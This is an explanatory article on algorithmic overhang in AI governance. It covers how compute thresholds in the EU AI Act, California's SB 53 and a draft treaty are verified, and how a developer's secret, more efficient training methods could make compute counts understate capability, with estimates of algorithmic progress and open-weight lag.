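# Algorithmic overhang in AI governance: how secret training methods can hide violations of AI rules

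## Training compute, training methods and the rules that count them

Algorithmic overhang is the extra capability that an AI developer can get from a given amount of computing power because its training methods are better than those an inspector knows of. It matters for AI governance because several laws and proposed treaties classify AI models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Such rules rely on developers getting roughly the same capability from the same computing power, so they work less well when one developer has a secret method that yields more.

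### Compute, algorithms and data

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called an architecture. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters until the model performs its tasks well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes three technical inputs to training. The first is data. The second is algorithms, the instructions that make up both the architecture and the training procedure. The third is computing power, or "compute", which carries out those instructions.

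The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is the number of these operations performed over the whole training process. People easily confuse it with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use Nvidia's A100 chip to show the difference. The A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Over a year that comes to roughly 10^22 FLOP, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take a thousand A100s about a year. In practice, chips run well below their top speed, and developers use larger numbers of newer, faster chips.

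Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments find chips easier to control than the other two inputs, data and algorithms. Large-scale training is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse to hand them over. Officials can count chips and measure their use. And a handful of companies dominate key steps in making them, such as chip design and the lithography that prints the circuits. Data and algorithms have none of these properties. Anyone who holds a file can copy it at almost no cost, and an engineer who knows a training method can take it to a new employer.

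### Effective compute

Two developers can spend the same number of operations and end up with models of very different ability. Effective compute puts both on one scale:

E = C × A

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, and A is the algorithmic efficiency of the training method, meaning how much capability it yields per operation compared with a fixed reference method, which has A = 1. Suppose the reference method needs 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to reach some test score and a better method needs only 4 × 10^24. The better method has A = 3, so a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^25 and produces a model as capable as one trained by the reference method with three times as many operations. A includes anything that increases the capability gained per operation, such as better data selection. Using a single number for A is a simplification, since a method may help more with some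 tasks than with others.

A factor of three is only about one year of progress at the historical rate cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute tracks risk better than raw compute does, but they consider it much harder to measure. An inspector can work out C, the quantity existing laws count, from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. To work out A, the inspector has to know the method and compare it with the reference.

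### What a compute threshold is for

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies or training is banned. The case for one rests on scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler consider all of these correlations imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

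They defend it on practical grounds. Developers can estimate the compute of a run before it starts, whereas capabilities can be tested only once a model exists. A cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms and university laboratories. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assume, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million and a run of 10^25 about $7 million.

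For these reasons, they want regulators to use thresholds only as an "initial filter". A model above the threshold would undergo evaluations and risk assessments, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Other fields of law use thresholds in the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, places extra duties on online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

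A filter based on training compute misses some risks. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised models, for instance in military use, could pose major risks with little compute. The filter can also miss gains from refinement after the main training run. Heim and Koessler, whose figures date from 2024, cite estimates that such refinement can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while usually adding only about 1% to the operations. They would still leave these operations out of the count, because developers refine the same model many times and regulators could not re-measure every version. Scher and colleagues point to OpenAI's o-series, models that gain ability by computing for longer while they answer, as an early sign that large training runs may not remain the bottleneck.

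Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that progress in training methods could soon make compute thresholds obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that the change is likely to be gradual and that regulators can adjust the thresholds. They add that, with a given algorithm, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model. Their reply is sound when progress is public, but a developer that has privately found a better algorithm can cut compute and keep the capability, and a regulator who follows the published trend will not see the improvement.

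### The figures in law and in draft

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk, version of 27 July 2026), the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026.

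The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the law allows for both. A provider may contest it by showing from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111*, also on the AI Act Service Desk, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. The recital counts compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, contrary to Heim and Koessler's advice.

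Article 51 also obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make that necessary. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let developers train more capable models without crossing it. But France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026 dozens of models were about to cross the threshold and the Commission had still not committed to changing it, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The consolidated text of July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25.

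California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a figure ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same figure. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model falls under it.

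New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier-AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws, but so far only through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would limit what states can demand of AI developers, though one of its sponsors now wants it to leave stricter state laws in place.

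MIRI's draft treaty is far more restrictive, and no government has adopted it. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because they think setting the limit too high is much worse than setting it too low. The ban would cover training runs as large as those behind some existing models. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They also expect models trained at the 10^24 limit to keep improving as training methods improve, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

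Under EU and California law, a developer that crosses the compute threshold takes on duties but breaks no rule. Under the MIRI draft, crossing the upper threshold is itself a violation. This gives the threshold a larger role than Heim and Koessler recommend, since they would let evaluations determine what a developer may do. Scher and colleagues answer that no one can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and that testing a finished model comes too late if the model is already dangerous. They have a point, but their design depends much more on the threshold. In Europe, the Commission can use other evidence to designate an unusually efficient model that stays under 10^25 operations, but a ban based only on operations has no other way to cover a model that stays under its threshold.

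### What a verifier does

A verifier is the inspector, regulator or foreign government that checks whether a developer follows a rule. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), the verifier's job is to confirm both that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the developer claims and that there are no undeclared ones.

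The first step is to find the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would track chips through the supply chain rather than search for secret data centres, partly because many scattered sites can now train one model together. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. The MIRI draft would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

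The next step is to establish what the chips did, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of its work, and the verifier checks whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a forbidden run. For example, a site with 10,000 A100s has 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the verifier can confirm 7.1 million of them, the remaining 100,000 could have supplied at most about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That is too little to break a ban at 10^24 FLOP, but more than enough for a run that requires approval under the MIRI draft.

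The register may be false, so the verifier also tests the declared training runs. It can repeat part of a run in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the result matches. Power meters can show whether the chips worked as hard as the declared runs would require, and devices on the cables can record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.

Little of this exists yet. Regulators today can mostly only request information. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate a model itself. It sent its first formal requests that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Compute figures still come from the companies. In November, an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act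 Newsletter #115* objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. SB 53 also relies on developers' own reports, and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The methods states could most readily use to check on each other are long-established ones. Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work need relatively little preparation, though their effectiveness would depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. No treaty yet obliges governments to admit inspectors, but Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could also begin at once if governments let them in.

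The technical methods are still proposals. Some AI chips already have security features that a verifier could build on, but Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around both on-chip and external monitoring until there is substantial further research. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed were years from use. One of the quicker candidates is a secure processor, attached to each chip, that checks the chip's activity against the declared work. They estimated that a version could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

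Many of these designs also try to hide the developer's code and data from the verifier, because no company or state would accept inspections that revealed its secrets. A verifier can therefore measure C reliably without learning anything about A. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from verification. They note that even proof that a training run stayed below a set number of operations does not show whether the limit addresses the intended danger.

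## What algorithmic overhang means

A verifier that knows how many operations a training run used still has to estimate what those operations could have produced. It bases the estimate on the training methods it knows of. If the developer has a better method, the estimate is too low by a factor of

h = A(private) / A(known to the verifier)

A(private) is the algorithmic efficiency of the developer's private methods, and A(known to the verifier) is the efficiency of the best methods the verifier knows of. Both are measured relative to the same reference method. The developer's efficiency advantage, h, is A(private) divided by A(known to the verifier). Suppose a developer declares a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and A(known to the verifier) is 2. The verifier expects an effective compute of 10^24 FLOP. If A(private) is 6, the effective compute is actually 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so h = 3. The algorithmic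 overhang is the extra capability that comes from this factor of three.

The overhang is thus a difference in what a model can do, while h is a multiplier on compute. The same h may matter little in a small run but a great deal in a run already close to a dangerous capability. Like A, h can vary from task to task.

The value of h is specific to each pair of developer and verifier. A laboratory might have h = 1 against a national regulator that has studied its methods and h = 4 against a foreign inspectorate that has not. When h is below 1, the verifier knows better methods than the developer does and may suspect a harmless training run.

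To bring h down to 1, a verifier needs to know how efficient the private method is, but not how it works. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes equipment that would let a verifier check a developer's records while holding only cryptographic fingerprints of them. The verifier would choose some records at random for analysis in a sealed environment and receive only the kind of answer both sides had agreed on beforehand. If that answer included a measurement of efficiency, the verifier could learn it without learning the method.

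Some secret techniques have no effect on h. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of better ways to divide work among many chips. These increase the number of operations a cluster completes in a day, so they raise C and leave A unchanged. An inspector who assumes that the chips ran at top speed has already accounted for this increase. One who assumes 40% of top speed, when the developer secretly reached 60%, will underestimate C by a third.

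### Other meanings of "overhang"

"Algorithmic overhang" has no settled meaning, so the definition above is a working one. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang*, uses the term for a different situation, where existing hardware could already run far more capable AI and only the algorithms are missing. A commenter objected that another writer had called the same situation a "hardware overhang", and that people evidently disagree about which of two opposite situations the word "overhang" describes.

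The more common term is compute overhang, also called hardware overhang. It usually refers to the possibility that chips will keep improving and piling up during a pause in AI development, and that developers will use them all at once when it ends. The LessWrong wiki entry *Computing Overhang* defines the term more broadly, as any situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its example comes from a 2010 report by US presidential advisers. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a standard production-planning problem. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

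*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, quantifies the worry about pauses. Plan A is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a deal between the United States and China. As Forethought describes it, the deal would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while computing power kept growing, reaching about 100 times its earlier level by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than without the pause.

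Researchers dispute how much this counts against a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that resumes work after a pause with more compute than when it stopped, and passes later milestones faster than if it had never paused. In this model, an early pause still reduces total risk, while a late one increases it. But the result for early pauses assumes that risk rises only in proportion to speed. *Against "Argument from Overhang Risk"* objects that people who raise the issue often don't say whether they think a pause would do net harm or just help less than expected. History offers little guidance, since *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) looked for other technologies that had behaved this way, and its short answer was that there are none.

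Algorithmic overhang concerns capability that a verifier does not know about and that the developer may already be using. Compute overhang, by contrast, concerns capability that nobody is using yet, though everyone may know that the chips exist. The two can multiply. If a developer's stock of chips grows tenfold during a pause and the developer privately finds a method three times as efficient, its effective compute can grow thirtyfold, while a verifier that counts only the chips will expect tenfold growth.

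Forethought also describes an "overhang of software techniques". Under Plan A, companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. A growing stock of banned techniques would then be available to anyone willing to break the deal. This is dangerous, but it is not an algorithmic overhang, because the verifier and the violator both know the techniques. The verifier must still account for them. If a banned method is twice as efficient as the best permitted one, a verifier that judges a run by the permitted method will underestimate by half what a violator could achieve, even though h = 1.

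### Three gaps

Discussions of secrecy in AI often run together three gaps that can change independently:

- The release gap is the difference in capability between released models, usually between the best closed model and the best open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.
- The publication gap is the difference in efficiency between a developer's private methods and the best published ones.
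- The verification gap is the difference in efficiency between a developer's private methods and the best methods its verifier knows of, which is what h measures.

The release gap is the easiest to observe, since anyone can run both models on the same tests. But it reflects differences in both compute and method. A closed model trained with ten times as many operations as an open-weight model will usually be more capable, even if both developers used the same method. And two released models can score equally well when a secret method let one developer train with a third of the other's compute.

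Comparisons of released models also leave out models that companies keep internal. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could perform at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition and did not plan to release that model for months.

Only the verification gap directly hides a violation. The verifier reaches its judgement by combining the operations it has counted with the efficiency it thinks possible, so a private method can mislead it only by being better than the methods it knows of. What the public knows affects the judgement only through what the verifier knows. Since the verifier can read everything in print, A(known to the verifier) is at least as high as A(public), the efficiency of the best published methods. It follows that

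h ≤ A(private) / A(public)

The publication gap therefore sets an upper limit on h. In the example with A(private) = 6, suppose published methods reach A = 2 and a former employee has told the verifier about a method with A = 4. The private method is three times as efficient as anything published, but h is only 1.5.

If the verifier knows only published work, the two sides of the formula are equal, so the verification gap is the same as the publication gap. Regulators are close to this position today because they learn about private methods mainly by asking. Outside researchers have the same difficulty. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, for example, examines innovations used in open frontier models, so a regulator who relied on it would learn nothing about techniques companies keep secret.

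The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* considers who should see algorithmic secrets under Plan A. Its options show how far the publication and verification gaps can diverge. Under the preferred option, almost all research would be public, so both gaps would nearly close. A second option, "filtered transparency", would admit US and Chinese auditors to the data centres but restrict what they could report outside. The publication gap could then be wide while h stayed at 1 for the auditors. The strictest option would keep researchers and auditors on site and stop them from sending any information out. The auditors would know the method but the government relying on them would not, so whether it faced a verification gap would depend on whether it trusted their judgement.

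As long as new methods are public, h stays at 1 and regulators can respond to progress by lowering the compute threshold. But *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, clusters too small for anyone to monitor will eventually be enough to train dangerous models, which limits how long regulators can rely on lowering the threshold.

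### Open weights, open source and published methods

The word "open" causes similar confusion. *In depth analysis open source practices in artificial intelligence* (2024), from the French data protection regulator CNIL, notes that in AI the word generally refers to publishing a model and its weights (its parameters) rather than its source code. The weights, which training produces, let others run and adapt the model but do not disclose which data the developer chose or how it ran the training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that open-weight models are rapidly catching up with closed ones in performance. This is evidence about the release gap, but it does not show how far published methods have caught up.

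An open-source model comes with its weights, its training code and enough information about its data for others to rebuild it. People disagree about how much information is enough. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, asks for data information detailed enough to "recreate a substantially equivalent system". A participant in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the Initiative's forum, doubted that anyone could do this without the data and wanted to see an organisation try. Blankvoort (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, takes the stricter view that developers must publish the training data. BLOOM comes close to this standard. According to Chatham House, a consortium of more than 1,000 researchers released the model in 2022 with open code and transparent training datasets.

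Published methods are architectures, training recipes and data techniques that a developer has described well enough for others to use. A company can publish a method without releasing the resulting model, or the reverse. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) describe AI more generally as a stack of components, each open to its own degree, and consider the choice between "open" and "closed" a dangerous oversimplification. Algorithmic overhang concerns only the components that affect efficiency, and licences are not among them. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama and Mistral's models are called open despite their restrictive licences, but a licence that limits commercial use does not stop a verifier from studying a method.

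### Applying the definition

If a developer releases a model's weights but keeps its training method secret, the publication gap remains, but a verifier can test the model. Suppose the model performs as well as one that would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train with the reference method, and the developer declared 10^24 FLOP. The verifier can then infer that A is about 6, but only if the declaration is true. The same test result could also mean that the developer used the reference method and hid five-sixths of the compute.

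A developer that publishes its code but keeps its data secret can also leave a verification gap. Data selection is part of A, so a developer that trains on unusually good data can have h well above 1 even if all its code is public. Even the most open option in the AI 2040 plan would keep some datasets and training settings secret. But outsiders could buy compute in the same data centres and experiment on partly trained models, which would let them measure some of the effect of data they could not read.

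A developer whose lead comes only from more chips has no efficiency advantage. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the compute used to train frontier AI has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. At that rate, a developer a year ahead of its rivals would train with four times as much compute. Its models might be much better than theirs, but h would be 1, and a verifier that counted its chips correctly would expect the difference.

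If inspectors have studied a secret method, h is 1 for them, however wide the publication gap. The method still gives the developer an advantage over its competitors, and a verifier in another country who has not seen it still faces the full overhang. The inspectors' knowledge goes out of date. If the developer's private methods improve at even the lowest rate cited in *The Closing Window*, an inspector who learns nothing new for a year will face h = 3.

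The hardest case is a method that two rival states each hold in secret. Both have a large advantage over published work, but h is 1 when they are compared with each other, because each can judge the other's declared runs by what its own secret method would achieve. This assumes that a state's inspectors know what its laboratories know. Cankaya assumes this as a worst case for the side under inspection, treating the verifier as a government working with all its domestic companies. In practice, a company may not have told its government about the method, or the government may not have told its inspectors. An international inspectorate without access to either state's secrets would face an overhang in both countries, even though neither state could use the method to mislead the other.

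## How far public methods lag behind private ones

The publication gap sets an upper limit on h, but outsiders cannot measure this gap directly without knowing the private methods. Researchers have instead measured how fast training methods improve and how many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Together, these figures give a rough value of h for a verifier that knows only published methods.

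### The rate of progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known historical estimate. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. Each result gives the model's loss, its average error in predicting the text, which allows a comparison between old models and new ones. To separate better methods from sheer scale, they fitted an equation of the form

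L = a / N^α + b / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the yearly gain in efficiency is the product of the two factors. After trying about 90 variants of the equation, they found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3). The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text before it is refined.

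Newer estimates are mostly higher and no more certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single capability scale. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the training recipe stays the same, and attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate is a gain of 6 times a year, but results from the three families differed so much that the range runs from 1 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes a third approach, based on prices, and estimates that better algorithms cut the price of running an open-weight model at a fixed score on a science test by 3.2 times a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

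The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, it plots the models that reached that level with the least compute so far and measures how fast the required compute falls. A commenter on LessWrong objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives an extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of more than 200 million.

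That essay, by a contributor to the 2024 estimate, gives a newer guess of 10 times a year once refinement after pre-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It also acknowledges that the 2024 estimate wrongly assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The critic Parker Whitfill calculates that correcting this could cut the growth rate to as little as a ninth of its original value. The flaw matters particularly here because the assumption rules out any gap between public and private methods.

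### Which innovations account for the gains

A yearly average is useful for estimating h only if progress is fairly steady. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that it was not. The 2024 estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the paper examines which innovations were responsible.

The researchers began with a small modern Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training, and the scheme that encodes each word's position in the text. Most of the replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains from the modern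 components also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer itself, gives a factor of 21.7, but making the changes together gave only 7.9.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM is an older architecture that reads text in order and carries a running memory. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a fairly high loss to 29 times at a lower one. Extrapolation puts the advantage at about 77 times for the larger training runs of 2017 and 352 times at 2023 levels.

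Dividing compute differently between model size and data also produced a gain that depended on scale. Influential advice from 2020 favoured larger models, but a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that developers should increase parameters and data at the same rate. The newer recipe performs about as well as the older one in small runs and better in large ones.

| Innovation | Efficiency gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of total gain (log scale) |
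|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Combined | about 3,360× | 100% |

The combined figure is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into units and many small innovations could explain the difference, or that they measured the LSTM's scaling slightly wrong. In small training runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the decade may have been 20-fold.

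These numbers are extrapolated far beyond the scaling experiments, whose largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Epoch AI noted that an earlier version of the paper projected its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The exact multipliers are therefore doubtful. The claim that a few scale-dependent changes dominate is more reliable, since it still holds when the measured difference between the two architectures' scaling changes by 25%.

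The paper also includes no experiments on data, which may matter more than architecture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested public model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 alongside public datasets from the same years. The early datasets held web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The later ones drew on the whole web and were filtered by classifiers trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Better data contributed more than better models, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important.

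If gains depend on scale, h does too. A secret method might give a factor of 8 in a small run and several hundred in a very large one, so a verifier that tests it only in small runs could badly underestimate it. The size of h also depends on when a developer gets ahead. If the Transformer's inventors had kept it secret in 2017, they would have had an h of about 77 in the largest runs of the day against a verifier that knew only LSTMs. At the average rate of progress, an advantage of that size would take more than four years to build up. In a period of slow progress, a developer could be a year ahead and have only a small advantage.

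The choice of reference method can also create the appearance of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger "mixture-of-experts" Transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout. A verifier that already knows about Transformers may therefore fall behind much more slowly than a rate measured from 2012 suggests.

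### How many months open-weight models trail

Epoch AI's latest general measurement, covering January to May 2026, found that open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day in the period, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. This standard is lenient, and the lag rose to six months when they instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher.

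The lag has not shrunk steadily. Epoch's previous measurement, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. An even earlier Epoch report, which *Beyond the Binary* cites, put the lag at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task.

Public test scores probably overstate the abilities of open-weight models, since developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* finds that these models lag by about 4 to 6 months on nine public tests and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones.

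The lag also varies by skill. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published measurements of the lag in hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, matched the strongest closed models from four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack alone, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It cautioned that the narrower gap did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. By October, a successor, GLM-5.3, trailed by 6 to 7 months in hacking on a separate index listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

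Open-weight models can lag closed ones by only a few months and still be much less capable than the best of them. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that GLM-5.2 had scored 51 on another combined index, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag does not predict how long an open-weight model will take to reach 60.

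Dario Amodei, the head of the US developer Anthropic, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Both can be true, since a model may do well on general tests and still lag in hacking.

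### Converting months into an efficiency advantage

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer whose methods are some number of months ahead has an efficiency advantage of

h = 2^(months / 8)

A lead of 3 months gives h = 1.3, 6 months gives 1.7, 12 months gives 2.8 and 24 months gives 8. Epoch's figure of 4 months gives 1.4, and the top of the private-test range, 10 months, gives 2.4.

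The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. In the table below, the 2.8× column uses the eight-month halving time, and the other columns use the low end, best guess and high end of Epoch AI's newer range.

| Lead in methods | 2× a year | 2.8× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 12 months | 2 | 2.8 | 10 | 50 |
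| 24 months | 4 | 8 | 100 | 2,500 |

The uncertainty is tolerable for short leads, but for a two-year lead it is so large that the formula is of little use. This is a reason for verifiers to prefer direct evidence about a developer's methods whenever they can get it.

### Less compute behind open models

The conversion also assumes that public methods lag behind private ones by as much as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. This would be true if open-weight developers trained with as much compute as closed ones, but they usually have far less. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

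A simple correction is possible. Suppose an open-weight model is exactly as capable as a closed model released some months earlier. The two then have the same effective compute, so if the open developer used fewer operations, its method must be better than the one behind the older closed model. Allowing for the progress of private methods since then gives

h = 2^(months / 8) × C(open) / C(closed)

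where C(open) and C(closed) are the training compute of the two models. With a lag of six months, an open developer that used 60% as much compute would have h = 1, meaning that its method was already as good as the private one.

The formula can give stranger results for real models. In Epoch AI's data, the version of DeepSeek-R1 released in May 2025 scores almost exactly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. Epoch estimates the training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude. The formula gives h = 0.16, as if DeepSeek's method were six times as efficient as Anthropic's. This is hard to believe, because Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers and has much more compute for experiments. Outsiders' estimates of the compute behind closed models could be far off, and R1 may be weaker in practice than its test scores suggest. Some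 of the compute behind an open-weight model may also have been someone else's.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The student gains abilities from the teacher's training, but the usual compute figures count only the student's training. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. A distilled model therefore makes its training method look very efficient, but the method works only if a stronger model already exists. Distillation also doesn't help a developer at the frontier build a more capable model than it otherwise could, because it has no stronger teacher.

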